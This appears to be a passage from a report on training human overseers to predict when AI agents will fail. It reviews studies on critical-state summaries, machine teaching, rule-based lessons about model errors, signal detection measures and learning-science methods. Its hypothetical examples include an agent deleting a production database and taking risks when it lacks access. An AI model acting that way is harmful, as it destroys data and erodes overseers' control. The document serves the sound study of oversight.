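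Huang and colleagues came closer to testing oversight. They showed 60 people two policies for steering a simulated car. One policy had trained for longer and could handle some traffic that the other could not. People who saw ten critical states from each policy said they would take control from the worse policy more often than from the better one. People who saw random moments or a one-minute video of each policy did not make this distinction.

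In theory, critical states can also show what an agent has failed to learn. If a car's list includes no red lights, the car may not have learned that stopping at them matters. But it is hard to notice what a list leaves out. In an experiment with 72 people, using the video game Pong, participants trusted a policy much less after seeing it take a wrong action, but not significantly less when its list left out an important situation. Almost half of those who had seen only correct actions still said they would take control in a similar critical state, though they would not have needed to.

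Important moments can also make different agents look alike. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may act similarly in the moments that matter most to them but differ greatly in overall ability. The selection also depends on the agent's own estimates. If an agent estimated that deleting a database would do little harm, the algorithm might not select the deletion as an important moment. Amir and Amir acknowledge that poor agents may fail to recognise situations that people would consider important.

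An overseer's course could combine the two approaches. A search for important moments can identify high-stakes decisions, and machine teaching can then look for the boundaries near them. Preferably, the organisation rather than the agent would judge which decisions are high-stakes. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes a method that aims to show people how an agent will behave if the situations it meets change after training.

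### Whether the assumptions hold

Machine teaching depends on people inferring an agent's rewards from examples, but many people don't. Lage and colleagues had 147 people study examples of an agent's choices and then predict more. In a simulation of HIV treatment, 78% described copying the action from the most similar-looking example, and only one person described reasoning about the agent's goal. Participants predicted correctly 45% of the time when the examples were chosen for people who copy and 33% of the time when they were chosen for people who infer rewards, compared with 25% for guessing.

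In a grid-world study, 27% of participants described inferring rewards and 15% described copying, while the other answers were too vague to classify. Those who inferred rewards got 66% of their predictions right, compared with 27% for those who copied. Narayan classified 15 of 25 learners as reasoning mainly about rewards and costs, and they mostly predicted better than the rest. Neither study shows that teaching people to reason about rewards would help, because those who do it unprompted may simply be better at the task. But a trainer should at least find out how learners are reasoning before choosing their examples.

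The method also assumes that the learner and the program use the same list of features. Some of Lage and colleagues' participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it responded only to the colour of the tiles. A feature the learner doesn't know about can be just as misleading. Suppose the robot also dislikes slopes, and the mud square it avoided was on a slope. The detour then shows only that the penalties for mud and slope add up to at least 2, but the learner attributes the whole penalty to mud and makes wrong predictions on flat ground. Designers can supply the full list of features for robots like these, but nobody can do so for a language-model agent.

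Another assumption is that the agent's weights stay the same. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied how people judge an agent that has changed. The 280 participants corrected a simulated agent's moves, and the program then offered a new policy that fitted their corrections. Most groups watched the old and new policies side by side before choosing which to keep. When the new policy was worse overall, participants chose correctly 72.7% of the time if they saw both policies on the map where the policies' scores differed most, and 42.0% of the time if they saw them on the map where they had just corrected the agent.

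This suggests that trainers should retrain overseers after an update on cases where the agent's behavior has changed. If an update raises the robot's penalty for crossing mud from 3.4 to 6, most of its journeys will stay the same. The trainer should look for the maps where they differ, such as one where the old robot would cross a single mud square and the new one would take 4 extra steps to avoid it. However, Solomon and colleagues tested whether people could pick the better policy, not whether they could predict what it would do.

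Finally, each constraint holds only if the robot took the best route available. If the robot crosses one mud square by mistake when the detour takes only 2 extra steps, a learner who trusts the demonstration will wrongly conclude that the penalty for crossing mud is at most 2 steps. This error will lead to wrong predictions on many of the maps where the earlier demonstrations had been enough to predict the route. The 2024 particle filter allows for mistakes by the learner but not by the robot.

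An agent is also most likely to make mistakes near a boundary, at least if it chooses more randomly when its options are almost equal. Huang and colleagues deliberately trained their driving policies to behave this way. For such agents, the demonstrations that would teach a perfect reasoner the most are also the least reliable, so it is especially important to repeat those runs.

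## Teaching people where a model fails

Machine teaching requires the agent's exact rewards, and nobody has those for a language model. But organisations often have records of when a system succeeded or failed. If the failures share a pattern, a trainer can describe it and teach overseers to expect trouble in similar cases. Most researchers who have tried this worked with models that answer questions or classify images, so the failures in their experiments are usually wrong answers rather than harmful actions.

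### From examples to rules

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tried to teach people the patterns a model had found in hotel reviews. Half the reviews were genuine, and paid writers who had never stayed at the hotels had invented the rest. A simple model could tell them apart 86% of the time. Some people read guidelines about the patterns, for example that invented reviews focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip. Others studied ten reviews with the words that most influenced the model's predictions marked in colour. One such word was "Chicago", because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city rather than a specific place in it.

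After these tutorials, people got about 60% of new reviews right without help. All five groups who had a tutorial beat an untrained group, but only two of the differences were significant. In earlier interviews, all 12 people who studied marked examples were confused about why the model had picked the marked words, and seven just memorised words or matched patterns. Still, nearly three-quarters of the people who took a tutorial in the main experiment called it useful.

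These tutorials could not have taught anyone where the model fails, because the model had classified every example in them correctly. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) taught people about a model's errors. Participants answered questions about short passages and could hand any question to a simulated AI, which was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others.

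The method assumes that people apply the lesson of an example to anything within a certain radius of similarity and otherwise keep their old habits. Someone who sees the AI fail on a question about a flowering plant might decide that it is bad at flowers, at biology, or at science in general. A program therefore chose each example and its radius together to improve the learner's decisions as much as possible. To mark the edge, it then showed two more passages, one just inside the radius and one outside it, where the AI's record was different, like the near misses in a set of contrasting cases. Finally, the learner wrote a rule in their own words.

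After nine such lessons, 25 of the 50 participants wrote accurate rules. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow, or about the type of question instead of its topic. One rule that was too broad was that the AI was good at "people", when it was good only at a narrower group such as musicians. The other 11 wrote rules that made no sense. In a comparison group that studied marked examples without the extra passages, only 14 of 50 wrote accurate rules.

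Participants then answered 15 new questions, and the researchers scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how well its words matched the correct one. People who had taken the lessons averaged 58.2 and untaught people averaged 57.6, although the untaught group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The taught group scored higher on questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6) but lower on questions they handed to the AI (50.7 against 57.8). They had become better at knowing when to answer a question themselves, but they still gave the AI too many that it would get wrong.

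People with accurate rules scored about nine points higher than the rest of the taught group. They may have been better readers, so this doesn't prove that the rules helped. More discouragingly, only half of the participants found the AI's weak topics, even though these were more clearly defined than any real system's.

### Having a program write the rules

If half of all learners draw the wrong lesson from good examples, a trainer might do better to tell them the rule. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces IntegrAI, a program that finds groups of similar cases and describes each group in words.

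The program looks for groups where people's habits let them down, which are not always the groups where the model is weakest. It starts from records of when people relied on the AI without any training. For each possible group N it calculates a gain:

gain(N) = Σ (loss from the person's habit − loss from following the rule)

The sum covers every case in the group. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0, the gain is the number of extra right answers. Suppose that on 100 photographs of motorways at night, people ignore the AI and get 60 right, while the AI gets 85 right. The rule "use the AI for motorways at night" then has a gain of 25. If people already relied on the AI for these photographs, the gain would be zero, and the program would teach a different rule instead. A course for overseers could apply the same principle by starting with the assumptions that most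 often mislead untrained people, such as expecting an agent to give up after a refusal.

To describe a group, the program gives a language model 15 cases from inside it and 5 from outside. It then looks for counterexamples, which are cases outside the group that fit the description or cases inside that don't, and asks the model for a better description. In one run, the first description covered motorways at night in any weather. It left out that the roads were empty, because captions mention cars only when cars are present. After the program found a counterexample, a busy city street at night that closely matched the description, the language model added that the motorway was clear and uncongested.

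In the lessons, people tried a case from each group, saw whether they and the AI were right, and then read the description and the advice. Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks: looking for traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from an image model, and answering exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. Some people, including some who had not had the lessons, also saw the program's advice on screen during the test.

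| Who answered | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after lessons and with advice on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, advice on screen only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, a significant difference, and people also answered faster. Another group practised with feedback on cases that an older program had chosen, but saw no descriptions or advice, and got 80.4% right. Because this group did not do significantly better than untaught people, Mozannar and colleagues conclude that familiarity with the task cannot explain the whole benefit. But this group and the one that had the full lessons were only 2.2 points apart, and with about 50 people in each,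 that gap could easily be chance. Much of the gain may have come from practice with feedback.

On exam questions, the lessons made no difference, and on-screen advice without lessons seemed to make people perform worse and more slowly. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was so much better than the participants that they had little to gain from overruling it. The model also explained its answers, and sometimes stated that the question could not be answered from the information given, so people already had reason to be careful.

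### Which failure patterns are worth teaching

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had not helped with GPT-3.5. They divide the method into four stages:

1. Choose a model and a set of questions, and separate the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong.
2. Have a program describe what groups of wrong answers have in common.
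3. Turn the descriptions into guidelines, such as "do not use the model for linear equations in one variable", and teach them.
4. Test whether the teaching worked.

The method could fail at any stage. For instance, a model's errors might be too scattered to form patterns, or the program might describe the patterns badly.

Stringham and colleagues use two numbers to decide whether a pattern is worth teaching. Let G be the group of cases that fit the pattern, W all the cases the model gets wrong, and C all those it gets right. Then:

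coverage = |G ∩ W| / |W|

error ratio = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ C|

Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall within the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones. A ratio of 0.5 means one wrong answer for every two right ones, so the model fails on a third of the cases in the pattern. Stringham and colleagues use 0.5 as their minimum but say the right threshold depends on the stakes.

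As an invented example, suppose that an agent fails in 40 of 200 recorded sessions, and a trainer is considering three patterns.

| Pattern | Sessions | Failures | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks a login | 30 | 12 | 12/40 = 30% | 12/18 = 0.67 |
| The task has more than five steps | 120 | 30 | 30/40 = 75% | 30/90 = 0.33 |
| The agent pays in a foreign currency | 4 | 3 | 3/40 = 7.5% | 3/1 = 3 |

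Most of the failures occur in long tasks, but the agent fails in 25% of long tasks and 20% of all tasks, so knowing that a task is long barely helps overseers predict failure. The foreign-currency pattern is a strong warning sign, but overseers would rarely need it, and it is based on only four sessions. The missing login is probably the best of the three patterns to teach.

Even that pattern needs careful wording. An overseer who predicts failure whenever a login is missing will get 12 hits and 18 false alarms. The number of false alarms per hit is 1 divided by the error ratio, so a pattern at the 0.5 threshold produces two false alarms for every hit. Someone who always predicted success would be right in 160 of the 200 sessions (80%). Following the login rule lowers this to 154 (77%), although the overseer now foresees 12 failures they would otherwise have missed. It is therefore better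 to teach overseers that "the agent fails in about 40% of sessions where it lacks a login" than to teach them to "expect failure when the login is missing". The first wording gives them a reason to watch closely without implying that failure is the more likely outcome.

To find out whether real models have failure patterns worth teaching, Stringham and colleagues used questions that were already labeled, for example by exam subject or school standard. On a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five standards with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one, which covered 11.2%. This excludes a standard on which accuracy was 0%. Other groupings might reveal more patterns, but the comparison suggests that as a model improves, a larger share of its remaining errors may occur on kinds of problems it usually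 gets right, in which case a short list of warnings will miss most of them.

High coverage can be misleading too. On the mathematics exam questions, all five subjects passed the threshold for GPT-3.5, so together they covered every error. But a person who learned all five warnings would distrust the model on mathematics without getting any better at telling which questions it could answer.

The patterns existed, but IntegrAI, the program meant to find them, often described them badly. Stringham and colleagues had a language model rate how well each known pattern matched the closest generated description, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect one. Its ratings agreed well with a human judge's. IntegrAI's average ratings ranged from 2.40 to 3.25 across different models and sets of questions. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better, with averages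 from 2.17 to 4.47.

A description with a rating of 3 can be too vague to use. For abstract algebra, IntegrAI's description was about "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which could apply to almost any hard question. The simpler method gave field extensions, eigenvectors and cyclic groups as examples, which a learner who knows some mathematics could recognise.

### What 20 people learned

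Stringham and colleagues also doubted the earlier study's measure of success, the joint accuracy of the person and the AI. Someone who foresees that the model will get a question wrong is still likely to get it wrong too when people working alone are right only 53% of the time. So they asked people whether they would use the AI for each question, without having them answer it, which is close to a prediction task.

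The 20 participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried online workers, but only two of six in a pilot seemed to have understood the task. For each of 20 exam questions, participants said whether they would use GPT-3.5, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then learned the descriptions of strengths and weaknesses that IntegrAI had produced for the 2023 study and went through the same 20 questions again.

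Scores rose for 18 of the 20 people. The average improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.0009) and large relative to how much people varied, at 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's d). But the results differed greatly between subjects.

| Subject | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Questions that fit no taught pattern | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
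| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| High-school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| High-school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

People improved on nine subjects, and the descriptions named eight of them. They got worse on four subjects that the descriptions did not mention. On moral scenarios, participants predicted failure 16 times before the lesson and 3 times afterwards. They had learned that the model tends to succeed on questions related to sociology, and they seem to have put moral questions in the same group. They made the opposite mistake on machine learning, predicting failure on questions the model could answer, apparently because they had learned that it tends to fail at mathematics with quantitative calculations.

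In the 2022 study's terms, these learners had set the radius too wide. A written description does not prevent this, because the reader still has to decide what counts as "related to sociology". Overseers would face the same difficulty with a rule that an agent "takes risks when it lacks access". They might apply it when the agent runs out of disk space, where it may not hold. A trainer could add cases from just outside each pattern, such as a moral scenario alongside a sociology question. The 2022 study did this with passages at the edge of the radius, but nobody has tested whether it would have prevented the losses here.

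Much or even all of the average gain may come from learning when to answer "uncertain", which is useful for an overseer but is not the same as learning to foresee failures. Five of the 20 questions fitted none of the taught patterns, so the right response to them was "uncertain". The score on such questions was zero before the lesson, when participants had no patterns to compare them with, and 0.63 afterwards. If that figure covers all five questions, they alone raised the overall score by 0.63 × 5/20, or about 0.16. By comparison, the average gain across all questions was 0.11 for participants with graduate training in computer science and 0.20 for the others, so the overall average must lie between those numbers.

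Participants saw the same questions before and after the lesson, and there was no control group, so some may have improved just because they had a second chance to think. The study shows that people can match descriptions to questions they have already seen, but it does not test whether they can do the same with new questions.

### Better judgment or more suspicion

A course can make overseers better at telling which cases the model will fail on, or it can just make them more suspicious. Signal detection theory separates the two effects. It assumes that every case gives the overseer some impression of danger, and that this impression is stronger on average for cases where the model will fail, though the two kinds of case overlap. The overseer predicts failure whenever the impression passes a certain threshold. Good training makes the two kinds of case easier to tell apart, whereas training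 that only makes overseers more suspicious lowers the threshold.

Suppose an overseer makes predictions about 40 cases, of which 10 will fail, and after a course makes predictions about 40 similar ones.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 10 failures | 4 | 8 |
| False alarms, out of 30 successes | 3 | 12 |
| Correct predictions, out of 40 | 31 (77.5%) | 26 (65%) |
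| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.03 | 1.09 |

The number of hits doubles, but sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", hardly changes. It is the distance between the average impression from failures and the average impression from successes, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Before the course, the hit rate is 40% and the false-alarm rate is 10%, so d′ = −0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.03. Afterwards, the rates are 80% and 40%, so d′ = 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09. The overseer can tell failures from successes about as well as before, and the main change is that they predict failure more often.

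The trainer could have got nearly the same result without a course. If the overseer had kept a d′ of 1.03 but lowered the threshold until they raised false alarms on 12 of the 30 successes, they would have averaged about 7.8 hits. The course therefore added about 0.2 of a hit. If the overseer had reached 8 hits with still only 3 false alarms, d′ would have been 2.12 and accuracy 87.5%.

An organisation may still want its overseers to be more suspicious. In the example, the overseer foresees four more failures but raises nine more false alarms. This is worthwhile if missing a failure is more than 2.25 times as harmful as a false alarm, and missing the deletion of a production database surely is. The trade-off gets worse when failures are rare. With the same hit and false-alarm rates in 1,000 sessions of which 10 go wrong, the overseer would again foresee four more failures, but false alarms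 would rise from 99 before the course to 396 after it, and colleagues would soon stop listening.

A trainer who wants to measure d′ should combine results from many people. One person's 40 predictions, with only 10 failures among them, give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.5, which is far too imprecise to detect an ordinary improvement.

Over-warning also occurred in a real experiment. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) used the hotel-review task with 234 people, some of whom first had a training session in "debugging" the AI. For each of eight reviews, they saw the AI's verdict and the words marked as its basis, corrected the marking, and said whether the verdict was right. They then got feedback. After this training, people relied on the AI less, and their judgment of when it was right did not improve, although the researchers had expected the training to improve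 their sense of when to trust it.

Early exposure to the AI's weaknesses may explain this, according to He and colleagues. The mix of training cases could also have contributed. The AI misjudged four of the eight training reviews, while the same type of model got 91% right when Lai and colleagues tested it on this kind of review. Someone who has just seen an AI fail that often has good reason to distrust it, unless they are told that the trainer picked the cases to include many errors.

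Any course built from incident reports will overrepresent failures, because nobody files a report on an uneventful session. Overseers still need plenty of failures to learn from, so trainers should tell them how often the agent fails in ordinary work and let them practise on a realistic mix of successes and failures before the course ends.

Reassuring people about a model also has risks. In the study by Stringham and colleagues, the largest loss came from a lesson about something the model did well. Scores for moral scenarios and machine learning fell by similar amounts, but the errors would have very different consequences for an overseer. Overlooking failures on moral scenarios leads to more misses, while distrusting good answers on machine learning leads to more false alarms. A trainer can't tell from the average score alone which kind of error has increased.

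### Inputs unlike the training data

All these methods start from recorded failures. As Stringham and colleagues point out, programs can't find and courses can't teach a failure pattern that has no examples in the data. An overseer therefore also needs a way to recognise cases that the lessons didn't cover. After the lesson in that study, people recognised such cases 63% of the time.

*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) and *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) both studied how people rely on a model's advice when its inputs differ from its training data. Researchers call these inputs out-of-distribution, and they call the change from familiar to unfamiliar inputs covariate shift. In some of the experiments by Liu, Lai and Tan, people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend or violate the terms of release;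 in others, they guessed someone's profession from a short biography. To create unfamiliar cases, the researchers could, for instance, train a model only on older defendants and test it on younger ones.

With defendants, people were less likely to follow the model's wrong predictions on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at catching a model's mistakes on unfamiliar cases. But people also agreed with the model less often overall on these cases, so part of the drop may come from general doubt, like the lowered threshold in the signal-detection example. With biographies, people agreed with the model more often on unfamiliar cases. An organisation therefore can't count on people without training to be more cautious about unfamiliar inputs.

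Liu and colleagues also let some people change the details of a case and watch how the model's prediction changed. These people found the model's help more useful, but their decisions didn't improve. In the tasks about defendants, they were more likely to fixate on features such as age and race and less likely to identify the ones that most affected the model's predictions. People who explore a model freely may mainly confirm what they already suspect, which is a reason to have a trainer choose at least some of the comparisons.

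Software can do part of this work by measuring how much an input differs from a model's training data. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) tested this with models for conditions such as skin cancer and Parkinson's disease, and found that showing people this kind of score helped them decide when to trust a result. An overseer could use such a score to spot inputs where the lessons about where the model fails may not apply.

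The score is of limited use here because it measures how unfamiliar a case is to the model, not to the overseer. It would stay low for a case that is routine for the agent, even if the overseer's lessons never covered it. It can also be high for a case the agent will handle correctly, since models often handle unfamiliar inputs correctly. An organisation that adds a warning based on this score should count its hits and false alarms the same way it counts an overseer's.

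## What the learner does: predicting, explaining and inventing

An overseer who is warned that a case is unfamiliar knows to be careful, but still has to work out what the agent will do next. How overseers practised may matter as much as which cases they saw. Using the same ten agent sessions, a trainer could state a rule and have overseers apply it, or let them look for a rule before hearing the right one. The trainer could also ask them to predict each outcome before seeing it, explain their reasoning, or correct someone else's wrong prediction. Psychologists have compared most of these activities, though usually in school and university subjects.

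### Efficiency and innovation

The psychologists Hatano and Inagaki (1986) introduced the distinction between routine and adaptive expertise. According to *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, routine experts stop learning except to get more efficient at what they already do, while adaptive experts are willing to let go of their first assumptions.

In that 2005 chapter, Schwartz, Bransford and Sears describe adaptive experts as strong in two dimensions of learning, efficiency and innovation. Efficiency is the ability to recall the right knowledge quickly and apply it accurately, as a surgeon does after performing the same operation hundreds of times. Innovation means going beyond what one already knows, which often requires giving up the quickest approach.

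Efficiency can support innovation, because an overseer who reads logs fluently has attention left to wonder which keys the agent can reach. But training only for efficiency makes likely problems routine, so it helps little with problems nobody expected. In a talk reported by the University Times, a University of Pittsburgh newspaper, Schwartz said that routine expertise depends on a stable environment. An overseer's environment changes whenever a new model replaces the old one.

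Wineburg's 1998 study gives an example of adaptive expertise. He asked historians who specialised in other areas, such as Asian history, to interpret some of Abraham Lincoln's decisions. College students confidently relied on assumptions from their own time, but the historians were much more likely to notice that they were making such assumptions, and they took the time to find out what they needed to know. An overseer would do something similar by noticing "I expect the agent to ask because a colleague would", and then checking how the agent had behaved when something blocked it before.

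### Being ready to learn

Most transfer tests give people one attempt at a problem, with no feedback and nothing to consult. Schwartz and Bransford proposed also testing preparation for future learning, which is how well earlier experience helps someone learn from new material.

Kay Burgess compared the two kinds of test by asking fifth-graders and college students to plan how to increase the number of bald eagles in their state. Neither group produced a workable plan. When Burgess then asked what they would like to know, the children asked about isolated facts, such as what eagles eat and how big they are, while the college students asked which ecosystems support eagles and what had caused the decline. Burgess did not test whether the better questions led to better plans.

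Overseers can often look things up too, at least before a new agent starts work. They may have its documentation, some logs and the developer's test results. A closed-book test would not distinguish an overseer who asks which company made the model from one who asks what the agent's token lets it access. However, learning on the job takes time, and during a nine-second deletion an overseer can use only what they already know.

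### The double-transfer experiment

Schwartz and Martin (2004) tested whether trying to invent a method prepares people to learn a better one. According to *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, students in 15 ninth-grade classes did the same statistics activities for two weeks. On the last day, they had to compare achievements measured on different scales, for example by judging whether a high jumper or a javelin thrower had broken a record by a more impressive amount.

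The usual solution is a standardised score:

z = (score − average) / standard deviation

If a jumper beats the average by 20 centimetres and the standard deviation is 10 centimetres, z is 2. A thrower who beats the average by 9 metres, with a standard deviation of 6 metres, has a z of 1.5, so the jump is more impressive.

Some students saw a graphical way of making such comparisons and practised it while teachers corrected their mistakes. The others spent the half hour trying to invent a method, and none found one that worked in general.

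All the students later took a test. Near the end, they had to decide which of two students in different biology classes had done better on their respective tests. Half of the students were also given a worked example earlier in the test, showing how to calculate standardised scores. This is called a double-transfer design because students had to use their earlier experience to learn from the example, then apply what they learned to the later problem.

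Students who had tried to invent a method and then received the worked example solved the problem about twice as often as any other group. The example did not help those who had practised the graphical method, although nearly everyone who received it followed its steps correctly. Without the example, the half hour of failed invention would have seemed useless.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the students who practised the graphical method, because they had learned to apply it to raw data and the final problem gave only averages and deviations. The experiment is therefore a good test of adapting to a new kind of problem, but it provides little evidence about which lesson is better for problems like the ones practised.

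A trainer could use the same design with overseers. Suppose two groups take different courses on one agent, and a new agent replaces it a month later. Half of each group studies five logs from the new agent, and then everyone predicts what it will do in new cases. The results might look like this invented example.

| Earlier course | Correct without the logs | Correct with the logs |
|---|---|---|
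| The trainer states a rule and overseers apply it | 50% | 53% |
| Overseers look for a rule, then hear the trainer's | 49% | 65% |

Studying the logs raises the second group's score by 16 points and the first group's by only 3, so the second course has prepared people better for learning about another agent. Without the logs, the courses seem equally good.

A longer study by Biswas and colleagues, also described in the chapter, suggests that such preparation can last. Fifth-graders spent about six hours building a diagram of how oxygen circulates in a pond. One group had a tutoring program that showed the right answers to quiz questions. A second group used the diagram to teach a computer character called Betty, asked it questions, and revised the diagram when Betty did badly on quizzes. A third group did the same but could also ask a coaching program for advice on learning and on checking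 Betty's knowledge.

About two months later, the children had to learn about the nitrogen cycle without this help. Those who had worked with the coach produced the best diagrams, followed by the others who had taught Betty. The children who had used the tutoring program did worst, although they had found the quizzes easier at first. Overseers could similarly write down rules that describe an agent's behaviour, use them to predict what it will do in new sessions, and revise them when a prediction fails.

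### Problems before instruction

Kapur's productive failure extends the idea of inventing first. Students work on a problem they don't yet know how to solve, and usually fail. A teacher then uses their attempts to explain the right solution. The attempt is supposed to make students recall what they already know, notice what is missing, and pay attention to the features that matter.

Sinha and Kapur combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (2021). On tests of understanding and transfer, students who tried the problem first scored an average of 0.36 standard deviations higher than those who had instruction first (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). If scores follow a normal curve, the average problem-first student would outscore about 64% of the instruction-first group. On tests of carrying out procedures, the difference was effectively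 zero (−0.03). The order may therefore matter more for predicting what an agent will do in new cases than for learning a procedure such as how to stop it.

Sinha and Kapur also report a much larger estimate, 0.87, which is meant to correct for journals' preference for positive results. Such corrections usually lower an estimate. This one used only statistically significant results, which come disproportionately from studies with large effects, so 0.36 is the safer figure.

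The benefit was larger when the teaching followed the design of productive failure closely. Effects tended to be larger when teachers built on students' own solutions, when students worked in groups, and when there was evidence that students had produced several solutions. But the studies that followed the design most closely were often the least controlled. In the 81 comparisons that assigned students at random and changed only the order, the lessons had on average 32% of the design's features. In the other 85, the lessons had 77%, but the groups could also differ in other ways, such as having different teachers, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra benefit came from the design. Kapur also has an interest in the result because he developed the method.

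Children in the second to fifth grades were an exception. They did slightly better with instruction first, perhaps because they knew too little to make useful attempts. Instruction first also had a small advantage for general skills, such as designing a fair experiment by changing one thing at a time.

Overseers need to know how to make a fair comparison to learn from contrasting cases. Chase and Klahr suggest that students left to experiment may try to produce a good result instead of finding out what causes it. Overseers might similarly keep rewording the instructions until the agent does what they want, without learning which change made the difference. A trainer should probably teach this skill before asking overseers to discover anything about the agent.

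### The case for instruction first

Cognitive load theory provides the main argument for explaining first. People can keep only a few new things in mind at once, and a beginner who searches for a solution may have no capacity left to learn from the search. A worked example shows the steps and lets the beginner concentrate on why they work. As people gain expertise, the example repeats what they already know and can hinder learning, so they should start solving problems themselves.

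This concern applies to agent transcripts, because someone still learning what a token, a volume and a staging environment are may gain little from guessing the agent's next command.

*Does Instruction-First or Problem-Solving-First Depend on Learners' Prior Knowledge?* (He, Fiorella and Lemons, 2025) tested both orders with the same material and two groups of university students. Students watched about 26 minutes of video instruction either before or after attempting a problem on noncovalent interactions, which are attractions between molecules or parts of a molecule that do not involve sharing electrons. For the problem, they looked at a drawing of a protein and predicted how each of two changes to its building blocks would affect an attraction within it. This is close to a prediction task with contrasting cases.

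The final test had three problems like the practice problem (near transfer) and three that used the same principles but needed a different solution (far transfer). Each set was worth 24 points.

| Average score | Introductory biology, 367 students | Biochemistry, 138 students |
|---|---|---|
| Near transfer, problem first | 6.34 | 9.47 |
| Near transfer, instruction first | 5.07 | 10.72 |
| Far transfer, problem first | 7.95 | 11.25 |
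| Far transfer, instruction first | 6.40 | 12.67 |

The biology students, who knew less about the topic, did better on near transfer when they tried the problem before receiving instruction. The biochemistry students did better when instruction came first. Both differences were statistically significant. They are the reverse of what cognitive load theory predicts, which is that beginners need the explanation first more than advanced students do. The researchers point out that the biochemistry students did not yet know how to solve such problems, so instruction could still help them. But that does not explain why the less knowledgeable students did better when they tried the problem first.

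The paper reports no significant difference in far transfer in either experiment. For the biochemistry students, however, it gives an F value of 4.14 with a p-value of 0.44, and that F value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04. If the F value is correct, the instruction-first group did significantly better there too. In both experiments, the problem-first group also saw the video closer to the test, which may have helped them remember it.

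The near-transfer differences were only a little over one point out of 24, so a trainer has little reason to insist on either order for everyone. The complexity of the material may matter more. In an experiment by Ashman and colleagues, described by He, Fiorella and Lemons, fifth-graders learned about energy efficiency. Children who had instruction first did better on familiar kinds of problem, but they did better on new kinds only when the material was complex. A trainer could therefore explain the tools and vocabulary first, then let overseers try to predict the agent's behaviour in short sessions before explaining it.

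### Explaining a prediction or correcting a wrong one

Making a prediction and seeing the outcome is already a useful exercise. Two common additions are having learners explain their reasoning, which psychologists call self-explanation, and having them find and correct a mistake in an erroneous example. Narayan cites research in which self-explanation helped medical students and younger science students. McLaren and colleagues had middle-school students correct wrong answers to decimal problems, such as an answer that might come from believing 0.34 is larger than 0.9 because it has more digits. These students did better on a later test than students who had only solved the problems.

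Narayan tried both additions with robots, using a version of the teaching loop in which learners see demonstrations, take tests and get feedback. All 39 participants saw the same demonstrations and the same test maps, but did different things with the maps:

- Fourteen people predicted the robot's route.
- Thirteen predicted the route and explained their reasoning.
- Twelve saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the correct one.

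The wrong routes were based on common mistakes people made in an earlier study. For example, some sent the robot through mud because they thought a mud square carried a smaller penalty than two moves. In all three groups, anyone who answered wrongly saw the correct route beside their own, so even the group that only predicted could learn from their errors, which made it a strong baseline.

Everyone took a test straight after the course, and 30 people took another 24 to 36 hours later. Narayan expected those who corrected wrong routes to do best and those who only predicted to do worst. The six hypotheses covered correct predictions, regret, how each changed by the second test, how much people felt they had learned, and how taxing they found it. The results supported none of them, and the p-values for differences between the groups ranged from 0.23 to 0.93.

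The abstract nevertheless says the findings suggest that explaining and seeing wrong demonstrations improve retention, referring to the change between the two tests. On average, the two groups that gave explanations made slightly more correct predictions on the second test than on the first, while the group that only predicted made fewer. But the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). Only eight of the 13 people in the self-explanation group returned for the second test, compared with 12 of the 14 who only predicted. The study is also too small to show that the methods don't work. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

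The explanations were more useful for showing how people were thinking. One participant wrote, "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously." Another was testing a theory about the value of a green shape, which stood for a recharging station. People who mainly reasoned about such benefits and drawbacks did better, but they were compared with only ten others, just two of whom mainly copied demonstrations. To find out whether reasoning this way helps, a trainer would have to teach it to a randomly chosen half of the learners.

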